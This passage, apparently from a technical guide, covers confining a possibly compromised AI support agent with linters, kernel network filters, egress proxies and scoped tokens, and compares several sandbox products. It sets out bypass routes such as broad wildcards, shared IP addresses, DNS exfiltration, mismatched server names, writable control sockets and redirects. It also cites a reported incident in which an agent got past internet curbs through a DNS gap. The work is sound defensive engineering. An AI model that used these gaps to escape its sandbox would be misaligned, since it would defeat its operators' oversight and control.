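L3M's linter reads the code after the compiler has worked out what every name refers to, so it recognizes a function even if it has been renamed or imported through another module. Missing such cases is the main weakness of a text search. The build fails if code creates a capability outside its own module or writes a file outside a short list of trusted modules.

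Eisenach and colleagues have machine-checked proofs for several parts of L3M, including one that an agent receives no capability its permissions don't cover. They don't claim to have proved that capabilities can't be forged, which depends on the linter. They argue, but haven't proved, that the separate checks together make the system secure. There is also no proof that malicious Lean code can't affect the machine while L3M loads it. The Terminal-Bench runs measured how much the restrictions hinder the agent and did not include attacks.

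Either approach requires a company to rebuild its tools in an unfamiliar language. Odersky and colleagues put the reusable part of TACIT at about 1,000 lines of Scala, plus a few hundred lines for a set of tools such as an airline's. The agent doesn't need to change if it can use MCP tools. Rebuilding the support agent's two simple tools is probably more effort than it saves. It makes more sense for agents that need to write and run programs.

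### Policy code inside the agent's process

Many products take the easier route of putting their policy checks in a library that the agent imports. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentKernel* that any code in the same process can bypass such checks. One of their examples is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the same process as the agents it governs. In SmythOS, an agent runtime, the permission checks wrap the objects that connect to storage and other services, so code that reaches the underlying objects skips them. AIOS, another runtime, can run agents inside its own server process, where they have direct access to its internals.

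The objection holds for agents written in Python or JavaScript, where code can usually replace a function in its own process while it runs. It is weaker against TapPass's client, because enforcement doesn't depend on that client. It also applies only partly to TACIT. The agent's code runs alongside the library that restricts it, but the compiler has already rejected any code that could get around the restrictions. A bug in the compiler or language runtime would remove this protection, which is another reason to add a sandbox.

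Zou and colleagues propose a security layer that every request to a model, tool or data store must pass through. They consider it secondary whether the layer runs as a separate program or as a library embedded in the agent. A separate program is safer, because an embedded library would put the layer's checks back into the agent's memory.

Even a separate program works only if the agent has no other way to reach the same services. Zou and colleagues say their whole security argument depends on this condition, and they leave enforcing it to whoever deploys the system. For the support agent, the company would have to remove any mail password from the process's environment and files, and block the process from connecting directly to the mail server or the admin API.

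## Refusing connections in the kernel

A malicious package in the support agent's process can build an admin request by hand, but the request must go through the kernel to leave the machine. The operator can block it there with a kernel filter, a set of rules that allow or refuse a process's network connections. TapPass treats this filter as its deepest layer because the rules hold even if an attacker has rewritten everything in the agent process.

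A kernel filter can match the process, the destination address, the port and the protocol. It can't match a URL, because the agent sends the URL only after the connection is open, and usually encrypts it. A policy that lists URLs therefore needs a second check elsewhere.

### One connection, from call to verdict

Suppose the company's admin API is at `admin.example.com`, and the policy lets the support agent reach only `gateway.example.com`. The malicious code's connection goes through these steps:

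1. The code asks a name server for the address of `admin.example.com` and receives 203.0.113.20. This question is itself network traffic, usually a single packet sent over UDP, a protocol for short messages.
2. The code opens a socket, the kernel's handle for a connection, and calls `connect()` with that address and port 443.
3. The kernel runs any checks tied to this call. Landlock compares the port with its list. If the operator has attached a program of their own, it can read both the address and the port.
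4. The kernel looks for a route to the address. If there is none, the call fails and the code gets the error "network is unreachable".
5. The kernel builds the first packet and compares it with the firewall rules, which can drop or reject it.

If any check fails, nothing reaches the admin API. Otherwise, the two machines agree on encryption keys before the code sends a request for a path under `/api/v1/admin/`. By then the kernel has already allowed the connection, and it can't read the encrypted request.

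This is why the admin API needs its own address. A separate address wouldn't help if a wildcard in the agent's list of allowed destinations covered it, and TapPass's sample list contains `*.tappass.ai` as well as `api.tappass.ai`. The operator should therefore list exact host names for the agent.

The filter also can't identify which part of the process opened a connection. TapPass tentatively proposes letting each tool add the destinations it needs and merging these into the agent's single list. Any code in the process could then connect to all of them. If the tools' servers are behind the gateway instead, the list can stay at one entry.

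### What each mechanism can match

Linux offers several ways to build a kernel filter, and most products combine them.

A network namespace is a separate copy of the kernel's network settings, with its own interfaces, routes and firewall rules. A new namespace has no connection to the outside. The host daemon can add a single link to an egress proxy, a program outside the agent's control that checks outbound requests before forwarding them. Wardyn (2026), an open-source sandbox manager still in pre-alpha, works this way. Programs usually find a proxy through an environment variable such as `HTTP_PROXY`, which malicious code can ignore. In Wardyn's sandbox, code that ignores the variable can't connect to the outside, because the only route is through the proxy.

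nftables is the Linux firewall. Its rules match a packet's address, port and protocol, and they can also match the user ID of the process that sent it. An administrator can replace a whole set of rules in one atomic step.

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks that they are safe and then runs them at chosen points. A program attached to `connect()` can refuse a connection or rewrite its destination so that it goes to a proxy. It applies to a control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together, so it can cover the agent and everything the agent starts.

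Landlock matches connections only by port. In SHADI, a launcher that runs agents in a sandbox, a policy entry such as `api.github.com:443` becomes port 443 on any host once Landlock enforces it, according to AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)*. Nearly every web service uses port 443, so Landlock alone can't keep the support agent away from the admin API.

| Mechanism | What it can match | What a process would need to get around it |
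|---|---|---|
| Network namespace with one way out | All traffic, whatever its protocol | Administrator rights over another namespace, to move there |
| nftables | Address, port, protocol, sending user | Network administrator rights where the rules are |
| eBPF on socket calls | Address and port, for a group of processes | Rights to manage eBPF programs, or a way out of its control group |
| Landlock | TCP port since Linux 6.7, with UDP port included in Linux 7.2 | No call removes the rules |

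Salaün's documentation for Linux 7.2 includes the UDP rules. AGNTCY lists Linux 5.19 as the first version with TCP rules, which is too early. An operator who relied on that figure could run a kernel that doesn't enforce the TCP rules.

### Why the agent process cannot remove the rules

Linux divides the administrator's power into named privileges. Changing routes or firewall rules requires `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, and moving into another network namespace requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` over that namespace. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that loading an eBPF program of the kind used for access control generally requires `CAP_BPF` or full administrator rights. The host daemon needs such privileges to set up the filter, but the agent process must start without them.

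The daemon should also set `no_new_privs`, a flag that stops a process from gaining privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`. Landlock requires this flag for any process that lacks administrator rights. The process can't remove Landlock's network or file rules, and any process it starts inherits them.

Linux lets a process without any privileges create a user namespace, inside which it has all of them. Those privileges don't extend to the firewall around the agent, and a network namespace created there has no outside connection. But they let the process run kernel code normally reserved for administrators, and a flaw in that code could let it escape its restrictions. Version 12 of Landlock's interface can restrict both creating namespaces and using privileges. Salaün advises restricting both, because restricting only one still exposes the extra kernel code. On older kernels, a system-call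 filter can block the process from creating the namespace.

Several smaller conditions also have to hold:

- A socket stays in the namespace where a program opened it, so the daemon should close all its open sockets before it starts the agent.
- The agent needs its own user ID, so that it can't take control of an unrestricted process belonging to the same user.
- If the filter uses eBPF, the agent must have no write access to the files that assign processes to control groups.

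The location of the rules also matters. TapPass plans to run a proxy inside the agent's own namespace. The firewall must then let the proxy out, and the agent can use the same opening unless the rules distinguish them by user ID. *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*, from Tensorlake, which runs sandboxes for other firms' agents, describes a safer arrangement. Both the proxy and the rules are on the host's side of the link, so even an attacker with administrator rights inside the sandbox can't edit the rules. Tensorlake identifies each sandbox by a source address that the host assigns.

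### One host name in the rule set

The support agent's policy admits `gateway.example.com`, but nftables needs an address. Before the agent starts, the host daemon looks up the name, receives 203.0.113.10 and loads these rules into the agent's namespace:

```
table inet support_agent {
  set allowed {
    type ipv4_addr
    elements = { 203.0.113.10 }    # gateway.example.com
  }
  chain outbound {
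    type filter hook output priority 0; policy drop;
    ip daddr @allowed tcp dport 443 accept
  }
}
```

The last rule admits TCP connections to port 443 at that one address. The `policy drop` setting blocks everything else, including the attempt to reach the admin API at 203.0.113.20. It also blocks name lookups, so the daemon writes the gateway's name and address into the sandbox's hosts file.

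These rules work as long as the gateway keeps its address. Many services sit behind a content delivery network, which may change the addresses for a name at any time. When that happens, the agent can no longer reach the gateway, even though the policy still allows it. The old address may also pass to someone else, and the rule will then let the agent connect to them.

The daemon could shorten the gap by repeating the lookup every minute, but whoever controls the domain name could then point it at a machine inside the company's network. The daemon should therefore reject any answer that contains an internal address, unless the policy explicitly lists that address.

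Looking up addresses more often doesn't help when several host names share one. Tensorlake gives the example of an address that serves fifty host names today and a different fifty tomorrow. A rule that allows the address allows all of them. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to reach a model provider's address can also reach any attacker's site that shares it.

For the support agent, the admin API would be the most dangerous service to share an address with the company's gateway. If the company puts both behind the same load balancer, their names resolve to the same address, and the rules above allow connections to both. The company can fix this by giving its own services separate addresses, but it can't do the same for services that others run.

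Wildcards don't fit this scheme either, because looking up `*.tappass.ai` can't produce a complete list of addresses. TapPass gives that entry as an example but doesn't explain how it would become a firewall rule.

### Redirecting everything to a proxy

The kernel's rules can send all of the agent's traffic to an egress proxy, at an address that the operator chooses and no other service uses, so the rules don't need to list outside services. The proxy determines which host name the agent is requesting, checks it against the policy, looks it up and connects to a current address. Because the proxy filters by name and looks the name up again, changes to a service's address no longer matter, and addresses shared by several services matter much less.

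Tensorlake enforces policies that contain only addresses in the kernel alone. If a policy contains even one hostname, nftables redirects all of the sandbox's TCP connections, whatever port they use, to a proxy on the host. The agent needs no proxy settings, and its code opens connections as if they were direct.

The proxy gets the original destination from the kernel's connection records and loads the sandbox's policy from a local copy. It can usually read the host name from the first bytes of the connection. It then resolves the name itself, caching answers for tens of seconds, and checks each answer against the forbidden ranges, which include internal addresses and the cloud provider's metadata service. If no acceptable address remains, the proxy refuses the connection rather than falling back on the address the agent supplied.

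If the proxy is down, the redirect leads to a closed port and the kernel resets the connection. The agent can't reach any host until the proxy returns, and it has no direct route around the proxy. This suits an agent that must not reach the admin API, but it means the operator has to monitor the proxy. Tensorlake also limits each sandbox to 64 proxied connections at once, so that one agent can't use up the proxy's capacity for the others.

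The proxy has to accept a redirected connection before it can read the host name, so a forbidden `connect()` call succeeds and the reset comes only when the agent sends data. A test that checks only whether the call succeeds would wrongly report a hole in the filter. An operator should instead send a request and confirm that no reply comes back.

Tensorlake's method also closes connections that a policy change forbids. Each policy update gets a new generation number. The kernel marks every new connection with the current number and drops packets from connections with an older one. TapPass, by contrast, plans to let traffic in progress finish. If an update fails partway and Tensorlake can't confirm that its rules are in force, it shuts the sandbox down, because going back to the old policy could reopen connections that the operator wanted closed.

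Tensorlake has published a description of this system but no tests of it, and no figures for how much the proxy slows an agent down.

*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the games company Roblox that uses eBPF to redirect traffic. Each agent runs in its own confidential virtual machine, which can prove to others what software it started with. The eBPF programs send all traffic in and out of that machine to a guard proxy in a second virtual machine. When two agents on different hosts communicate, their guards open an encrypted connection, check each other's proof and issue a short-lived token before any of the agents' data passes.

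Wu and colleagues call the result "no-bypass", but this is a design goal. Their paper is only a few pages long, reports no tests or measurements, and doesn't name the points in the kernel where the programs attach. The attachment points matter because a program attached only to IPv4 `connect()` calls would miss IPv6 traffic and UDP messages that a process sends without connecting first. If a redirecting program failed to load, traffic could also take its ordinary route. A namespace with no other route protects against both mistakes, so the two methods work well together.

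### Decisions at run time

Sandlock, by Wang and Zheng, handles host names without administrator rights, so a developer can use it to confine an agent's commands on an ordinary workstation. Before the program starts, Sandlock loads fixed rules, such as which folders are readable and which TCP ports are permitted, into Landlock and a system-call filter. A supervisor, which is a separate process outside the sandbox, handles decisions that depend on the details of a call.

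When the policy names hosts, the kernel pauses each `connect()` call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination from the program's memory, checks it against the permitted addresses, and makes the connection itself on a duplicate of the program's socket. If it approved the original call instead, the kernel would read the destination from the program's memory again, and another thread could have changed it after the check.

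Sandlock looks up each host name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses those addresses until the sandbox ends, so nobody can redirect a permitted name later. It does not allow wildcards because every entry has to resolve to definite addresses. Fixed addresses suit commands that run for a few seconds. A support agent that runs for weeks would lose its connection to the gateway as soon as the gateway's address changed, and would need a restart or a proxy.

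The program that starts the sandbox can also tighten the policy while it runs. It might let a setup script download packages, for example, and then cut off all network access before the first untrusted program starts. Wang and Zheng allow only tightening, so this doesn't create a way to gain permissions.

They measured the cost on a workstation running Linux 6.18:

| Measurement | Without a sandbox | With Sandlock |
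|---|---|---|
| Extra time to start a command | – | about 5 ms |
| Median round trip for a 256-byte message, with the supervisor checking each send | 20 µs | 55 µs |
| 99th percentile of the same round trip | 33 µs | 114 µs |

A call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so the extra microseconds would make no noticeable difference to an agent. If the policy lists only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it alone, with no added delay per call.

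Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its policies, and all ten gave the expected result. In the two network checks, a connection to a host on the list succeeded and a connection to a host outside it failed. This shows that the rules work in simple cases, but none of the tests involved a deliberate attempt to escape the sandbox.

### Traffic that the rules can miss

**Name lookups.** An agent that can look up any name can send data out inside those names, because the name server forwards lookups to other servers. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on a 20 September incident, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of name lookups. OpenAI has since blocked that gap at two independent layers. The simplest remedy is to give the agent no name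 server. An agent that uses a proxy can pass it the host name and let the proxy do the lookup, as SHADI's proxy setting does. Tensorlake's agents still make their own lookups, so its proxy intercepts them and blocks those for forbidden names. Wardyn lists data leaks through name lookups among its open risks.

A redirect for TCP doesn't catch UDP, which HTTP/3 uses. Landlock can't restrict UDP before version 10 of its kernel interface. The support agent doesn't need UDP, so its operator can block all of it, and most web clients will then fall back to TCP. Tensorlake instead allows UDP to named hosts. When the agent looks up one of these hosts, Tensorlake's proxy adds the address to the kernel's list of allowed addresses before returning the DNS answer, and the entry expires when the answer does.

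An nftables table of type `ip` covers only IPv4, not IPv6. The example above uses `inet`, which covers both, and refuses any traffic it doesn't list. Landlock's TCP rules have a similar gap because, as Salaün notes, they don't apply to related protocols such as Multipath TCP. If a namespace's only link leads to the proxy, none of these protocols has a direct route out.

Traffic over Unix sockets, such as the ones LatchGate uses, stays on the machine and doesn't pass through the firewall. Anyone who can connect to the control socket of a container manager such as Docker can usually take over the host.

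SHADI has an optional socket of this kind, which lets another program change a running sandbox's policy. SHADI creates the socket in the temporary directory, which agents can often access. If the agent could connect to the socket, it could use it to gain more permissions. Changes to the list of permitted commands take effect immediately, and SHADI's proxy applies new network permissions. The operator should leave the feature off or keep the socket where the agent can't reach it.

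The host can hide such a socket from the agent, as with LatchGate's admin socket, or set its permissions so that only the daemon's user can connect. Landlock can also refuse connections to socket files, starting with version 9 of its interface. Linux also has local sockets that have a name but no file. A separate network namespace cuts the agent off from the host's sockets of this kind, and Landlock can do the same starting with version 6.

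These mechanisms are all part of the kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat them all. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine with its own kernel for hostile code on shared machines. Wardyn uses gVisor by default, a program that handles most of the agent's system calls itself and so exposes less of the real kernel. Either a virtual machine or gVisor would suit an agent that reads sensitive tickets.

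### Starting without the filter

Some machines can't enforce the rules, and products handle this differently. Sandlock checks the kernel at startup and won't run if Landlock's interface is older than version 6, which was introduced in Linux 6.12.

Under TapPass's plan, an agent on Linux won't start if the host can't create its network namespace, but missing Landlock support would only trigger a warning. On macOS and Windows, the first version would skip the whole kernel layer and note this in the audit log. Malicious code on those systems could then connect to the admin API directly, and only the limits on the agent's token would stop its request.

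In the kernel documentation, Salaün strongly encourages developers to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. That advice makes sense for a program that restricts itself as a precaution, such as a document viewer, which would run on an old kernel anyway and is safer with partial protection than with none. It does not support TapPass, because the operator decided what the support agent may do on the assumption that the filter exists. If the filter is missing, the agent can reach more than anyone approved.

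SHADI enforces the same list of permitted hosts differently depending on the setup. When its proxy is running, it limits connections to the exact hosts listed, but when only the kernel enforces the list, it restricts ports and allows any host. On Windows, according to AGNTCY, SHADI doesn't apply the list at all. An operator who wrote the policy on Linux and copied it to a Windows machine could easily miss the difference, because the file itself would produce no error. SHADI can still block the network completely on Windows, which is enough for agents that work only with local files.

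Wardyn lets the operator's policy set a minimum level of isolation and refuses to start a run on a machine that can't provide it. TapPass's control plane could similarly withhold tokens from any host that sends the audit event already planned for a missing kernel layer. Staff who need to run the agent on a Mac or a Windows laptop can put it in a Linux virtual machine, where all the mechanisms described here are available.

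## Checking the URL in a proxy

The kernel filter can restrict the support agent's outbound traffic to an egress proxy, which forwards or blocks each request. The proxy can apply finer rules if it can read more of the request. TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses, encrypts nearly all of this traffic, so a proxy that only relays it can read the server's name but not the contents of the request.

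TapPass separates agents' requests to `/v1/messages` from operators' requests under `/api/v1/admin/` by path, so a proxy that reads only hostnames can't distinguish them.

### What a proxy can read

A program configured to use the proxy starts an HTTPS connection with an unencrypted request, such as `CONNECT gateway.example.com:443`. The proxy checks the host and port, connects to the gateway, and passes encrypted bytes between the program and the gateway.

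A program that doesn't know about the proxy sends no such request. However, the TLS handshake that sets up its encryption normally includes the server's name in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Tensorlake's proxy can read this field from redirected connections. Vercel also filters its sandboxes' traffic by SNI and rejects forbidden names during the handshake, before the sandbox has sent any data.

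The proxy has to decrypt a request to read its method and path. It answers the agent in the gateway's place, checks the decrypted request, and forwards it to the gateway over a second encrypted connection. The agent's software accepts the connection to the proxy only if it trusts the proxy's certificate. The host therefore has to add the proxy's certificate authority (CA), which signs that certificate, to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.

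| What the proxy reads | Finest rule it can apply | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname in a `CONNECT` request | Allow `gateway.example.com` on port 443 | Software that uses the proxy |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | Allow `gateway.example.com` on port 443 | Redirected traffic and a readable name |
| Method and path | Allow only `POST /v1/messages` there | A CA that the sandbox trusts |

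*Security*, a documentation page from the access-control software vendor Permit, describes an egress proxy that by default relays HTTPS without decrypting it. Path and method rules have no effect on HTTPS traffic to a domain until the operator turns on interception for that domain, so operators can easily believe their path rules are working when they aren't.

### Hidden and mismatched names

The agent supplies both the hostname and the SNI, so compromised code can send misleading ones. Many websites share a front-end server, which picks the site from a header inside the encrypted request. A connection opened for a permitted site could therefore carry a request for another site on the same server. Some servers reject such mismatches, but operators can't rely on this. A proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the names itself. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell does this by default for the web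 traffic it decrypts, even if the operator has written no path rules.

A TLS extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name. The client encrypts the real name with a public key that the site publishes in its DNS records, so the handshake shows only a general name, usually the hosting provider's. A proxy that filters by SNI then can't identify which of the provider's sites the agent is connecting to.

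If the general name isn't on the allowlist, the proxy refuses the connection, which is safe but may break a permitted service. The operator shouldn't fix this by adding the general name, because that would allow every site behind it. It's better to keep the agent from getting the keys, either by giving it no name server or by having the proxy answer its lookups and leave the keys out. The proxy should still refuse the general name, because malicious code could include a key.

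OpenShell also has a mode for ordinary TCP programs that identifies the host without relying on the handshake. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the OpenShell supervisor answers lookups for permitted hosts with made-up addresses. When the agent connects to one of these, the supervisor matches the address to its hostname and connects to a real address recorded during the lookup. This works even if the SNI is encrypted. But the supervisor doesn't inspect what the connection carries, so it can't detect a request for a different site on the same server.

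### One host for the model and the admin API

TapPass gives `https://api.tappass.ai/v1` as the address for model calls but doesn't name the host that serves the admin API. The sample code in TapPass' *Admin Client* connects to port 9620 on the local machine, which looks like a test installation rather than the hosted service.

TapPass claims that a compromised agent can't reach the admin API, but its sample allowlist includes the wildcard `*.tappass.ai`, so it matters which host serves that API. In the table below, `admin.tappass.ai` is an invented name for a separate admin host.

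| What the policy allows | Admin API on `api.tappass.ai` | Admin API on `admin.tappass.ai` |
|---|---|---|
| Any host matching `*.tappass.ai` | Reachable | Reachable |
| Only the host `api.tappass.ai` | Reachable | Blocked |
| Only `POST /v1/messages` on `api.tappass.ai` | Blocked | Blocked |

The wildcard in the sample list lets the agent reach the admin API on any host under `tappass.ai`. The admin API might still refuse the agent's token, but the network layer would add no protection. The wildcard also allows traffic to `app.tappass.ai`, which serves the links for enrolling hosts, and to any host that TapPass later adds under the domain.

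OpenShell, which TapPass uses for its sandbox, wouldn't catch this mistake. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, it rejects a wildcard as broad as `*.com` but accepts one like `*.example.com`.

One fix, as with the kernel filter, is to put the admin API on a separate host and use an allowlist of exact hostnames. The proxy then doesn't have to decrypt anything. The two hosts shouldn't share a front-end server, or a mismatched request could still get through. The gateway's host should also reject every path under `/api/v1/admin/`, in case someone leaves an old route in place.

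The other fix is to keep the shared host and allow only the methods and paths the agent needs. A company that uses a hosted control plane may have to do this, because it can't move the provider's admin API. One that runs its own control plane should move the admin API to a separate host, since a hostname rule is easier to get right.

### Method and path rules in OpenShell

OpenShell's network rules can specify the host, port, calling program, method and path. A rule for the support agent's model calls could look like this:

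```yaml
network_policies:
  model_gateway:
    endpoints:
      - host: gateway.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /v1/messages
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
```

If the agent's process requests `/api/v1/admin/policies`, the proxy finds no matching rule and returns a 403 error.

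Two of these lines are easy to leave out. Without a `protocol` line, OpenShell doesn't apply method or path rules. Without `enforcement: enforce`, it uses audit mode, which logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to check that the rules fit the agent's normal traffic. If the admin API is on the same host, operators should use audit mode only in a test environment, because it would let admin requests through.

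In OpenShell path patterns, `*` can match any number of characters, including slashes, whereas in most command shells it stops at a slash. A pattern like `/*v1/*`, meant to cover all the model endpoints, would therefore also match `/api/v1/admin/policies`. Using an exact path avoids this.

The ready-made access levels don't check paths. NVIDIA defines `read-write` as six HTTP methods on any path, including POST, so on a shared host it would allow changes through the admin API. `read-only` would block the model call, which uses POST, but still let the agent read admin data.

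A deny rule can block part of a host that is otherwise open, and it overrides any allow rule. One example in NVIDIA's guide blocks POST requests under `/admin/`. An operator who copied it for TapPass would have to change the path and cover PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which often change or remove data. Allowing only the requests the agent needs is safer, because the proxy then blocks any admin operation added later.

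The proxy and the server might also interpret the same path differently. For example, one may treat `%2F` as a slash while the other leaves it encoded, so the proxy approves one path and the server acts on another. By default, OpenShell rejects paths containing encoded slashes. Operators can allow encoded slashes for services that need them, such as the npm package registry, but shouldn't do so for a host with an admin API.

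Path rules don't help when every operation uses the same URL. MCP servers usually work this way, with the tool's name in the request body. This matters for TapPass because its design includes an MCP server with admin operations. OpenShell can read MCP requests and allow only named tools, such as `read_ticket` and `save_draft`. If a request contains several calls and the rules forbid one of them, OpenShell rejects the whole request. It doesn't check the server's responses.

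The `binaries` entry restricts which programs can use the rule. OpenShell records a program's cryptographic fingerprint when it first detects the program, and refuses connections if the file later changes. The restriction can keep a coding agent's other tools away from a host that only `git` needs. It's less useful for the support agent, because a malicious Python package runs inside the same `python3` program as the client library. OpenShell also checks a program's ancestor processes, so a rule for a launcher covers everything it starts.

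TapPass can't yet offer all of this to its customers. The network section of its sample policies lists only domains, so TapPass would have to add fields for methods and paths before operators could use them in its own policy format.

### Cloudflare's per-sandbox certificate authority

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that handles a sandbox's HTTPS requests with program code instead of a fixed rule format. When a sandbox starts, Cloudflare creates a CA for that sandbox alone and makes the sandbox trust it. A separate network process on the same machine intercepts each connection, reads the hostname from the SNI and presents a certificate for it. The process then passes the decrypted request to a handler, a short JavaScript function that the sandbox's developer writes. The handler runs outside the sandbox and can forward, change or refuse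 the request.

For the support agent, a handler modelled on the samples in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* could look like this:

```javascript
export class SupportSandbox extends Sandbox {
  enableInternet = false;
  allowedHosts = ["gateway.example.com"];
}

SupportSandbox.outboundByHost = {
  "gateway.example.com": (request) => {
    const url = new URL(request.url);
    if (request.method === "POST" && url.pathname === "/v1/messages") {
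      return fetch(request, { redirect: "manual" });
    }
    return new Response("Forbidden", { status: 403 });
  },
};
```

The `enableInternet` line is necessary because handlers receive only traffic on ports 80 and 443. They could not block requests to an admin API on port 8443, for example. When the setting is `false`, Cloudflare allows only DNS lookups and traffic on those two ports, and only to destinations that the developer permits.

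A handler can apply almost any rule, including ones that depend on which sandbox sent the request. But a mistake in the code can allow requests to every path on the host, and a reviewer has to read JavaScript to find it. Developers should test each handler with a forbidden path as well as a permitted one.

The products also treat open connections differently when a rule changes. Cloudflare applies the new handler to the next request, even on an existing connection. OpenShell closes connections that began under the old policy. In Permit's proxy, a decrypted connection keeps the rules it started with, although the proxy still checks each new request for revocation. A relayed connection continues until the client closes it or it sits idle for too long. Cloudflare's or OpenShell's approach would be best for an operator who has just withdrawn a permission.

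### The costs of decryption

Freestyle, which hosts sandboxes, warns that a proxy that decrypts traffic can read credentials, cookies and message bodies. For the support agent, those bodies include every customer ticket that goes into a prompt. The company should therefore protect the proxy as carefully as the ticket system, and log each request's method, path and decision but not its body.

OpenShell decrypts all the TLS traffic it detects by default, but the operator can set `tls: skip` for hosts that need only a hostname rule. That setting also disables the check for mismatched names, so it suits hosts that have their own server.

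Interception breaks programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs) or accept only one particular certificate, because they reject the proxy's certificate. According to Cloudflare's *outbound traffic*, the company's sandboxes make a "best effort" to add the proxy's CA wherever common Linux systems and languages look for one. Interception also fails if the server expects the client to present its own certificate, because the proxy doesn't have the matching private key. The setup in Freestyle's guide blocks HTTP/3 so that programs fall back to HTTPS that the proxy can inspect.

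These failures are easy to notice, and they create pressure to exempt the affected host from decryption. If that host also serves the admin API, the exemption disables the path rule that blocks it. Only the operator should be able to grant exemptions, and no host that serves the admin API should get one.

The proxy also gives attackers a new target, the CA's private key. Anyone who steals it can impersonate any website to every program that trusts that CA. OpenShell and Cloudflare both limit this risk by creating a new CA for each sandbox, and Cloudflare never shares the private key between sandboxes. Nobody should install a sandbox's CA on the host or on staff laptops.

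The agent no longer sees the real server's certificate, so the proxy has to verify it. The proxy also has to parse whatever a compromised agent sends, and a bug in the parsing code could let the agent take over the proxy. Running one unprivileged proxy per sandbox limits the damage to one agent's traffic, but uses more memory. *Network filter*, from the documentation of a tool called agent-sandbox, reports that the tool's proxy uses about 25 MB per sandbox and that a helper inside the sandbox uses about the same amount.

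### Where the proxy must run

The proxy has to run where the agent can't change or replace it, because an attacker who controls the proxy can ignore its rules. It needs its own process and user ID, and the agent must not be able to write to the proxy's configuration or read its private key.

TapPass plans to run its proxy inside the agent's network namespace, which would require an opening in the firewall and put the proxy on the same local network interface as the agent. The agent could try to connect to any control port the proxy opens there. If the two also shared a user ID, the agent could stop the proxy and might be able to read its memory. Moving the proxy to the host's side removes these risks.

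In agent-sandbox, the proxy that checks the policy runs on the host. A small bridge inside the sandbox copies bytes to it through a Unix socket. The agent might be able to tamper with the bridge, but this wouldn't widen its access, because the bridge holds no rules and has no other route out of the sandbox. OpenShell uses a similar split. Under Docker, the agent's container has no network connection and can send requests only to the supervisor, through a private socket. Permit's proxy covers only the traffic sent to it, so the operator has to block every other route.

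A proxy on the host can usually reach internal services that the agent can't, so it must keep the agent from reaching them through it. Permit's proxy rejects internal addresses before and after it looks up a name. It looks up a name only after a rule permits the request, which also prevents the agent from sending out data hidden in lookups of forbidden names. Agent-sandbox also rejects unusual spellings of an address, such as an IP address written as one long number.

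OpenShell allows an exact hostname to point to a private address, which a company needs if its gateway is on an internal network. It always blocks loopback addresses, which lead back to the proxy's own machine, so an agent couldn't use the proxy to reach an admin API on port 9620 of that machine.

### What allowed destinations still permit

Even if every rule works as intended, an agent can misuse the destinations it is allowed to reach, most simply by uploading data. For example, a coding agent may need access to a public code-hosting site where anyone can open an account. Malicious code in the agent could send private files to an attacker's account there, and a hostname rule would allow it. Agent-sandbox's documentation lists this kind of leak among the threats its network filter doesn't address.

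If a site puts the account name in the URL path, a rule that allows only the company's own projects blocks uploads to other accounts. On other sites, it helps if the proxy supplies the login and discards any login the agent sends. Allowing only GET requests stops ordinary uploads, but code can still put data in the URL of a GET request. Rate limits only slow this down. Permit's default is 600 requests per minute to each host, so an agent that hid 1,000 characters in each URL could send a host 600,000 characters a minute. If the store that holds the request counts fails, the proxy lets requests through without counting them.

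The proxy can also search the content of requests. OpenShell includes a sample filter that looks for keys beginning with `sk-`, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that it will find or fully remove them. Such a filter can help prevent accidental leaks, but an attacker can encode the data so that no pattern matches. If possible, the operator shouldn't give the same agent both private data and a public site it can write to. If the job requires both, a person can review what the agent publishes.

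An allowed service may also act for the agent. If a company lets an agent start jobs on a build server that holds an operator's key, a job could use the key to change the agent's policy, which makes the build server an upward channel. Only the agent's permitted request to the build server would pass through the egress proxy. TapPass's gateway could cause the same problem if someone registered the admin MCP server as one of the tool servers it forwards calls to.

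To prevent this, the operator should review what each allowed service can do and assume the agent can do it too. Services that agents can reach shouldn't hold admin credentials, and the gateway should check every tool call against the calling agent's own policy. Cloudflare's example handler for file storage adds the sandbox's own ID to every path, so one sandbox can't request another's files. A company can review its own services, but it can rarely find out everything an outside service will do on request.

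An allowed server may answer a request with a redirect to a different address, which most web software then follows. If the agent's software follows the redirect, the new request goes through the proxy, which checks it as usual. A hostname rule would still permit a redirect to an admin path on the same host, so blocking that redirect requires a path rule. The risk is greater if the proxy itself follows redirects after checking only the first address. The proxy should return the redirect to the agent instead, which is the purpose of `redirect: "manual"` in the Cloudflare example.

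Everruns, a library for building agents, takes the same approach. Its standard web client never follows redirects, and it checks each address against the request's own list and, if the operator has enabled one, a list for the whole host. A developer can replace this client with one that follows redirects, so reviewers should look for that. The checks apply only to code that uses the library, so compromised code could open its own connection unless the kernel blocks it. Redirects that an outside service follows on its own servers never pass through the company's proxy, so the operator should allowlist a service that fetches addresses on request only if the agent needs it.

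## Tokens that carry no admin rights

If the kernel filter is missing or a proxy rule is too broad, an admin request from the support agent can still reach the control plane. The server there uses the request's token to determine whether to accept it. TapPass issues agent tokens without admin scope, so the server should refuse the request.

### What the token contains

TapPass issues agent tokens that last five minutes and work for one sandbox only. A token for the support agent could contain these fields:

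```json
{
  "iss": "https://control.example.com",
  "sub": "support-agent-01",
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "scope": "model:call ticket:read draft:save",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
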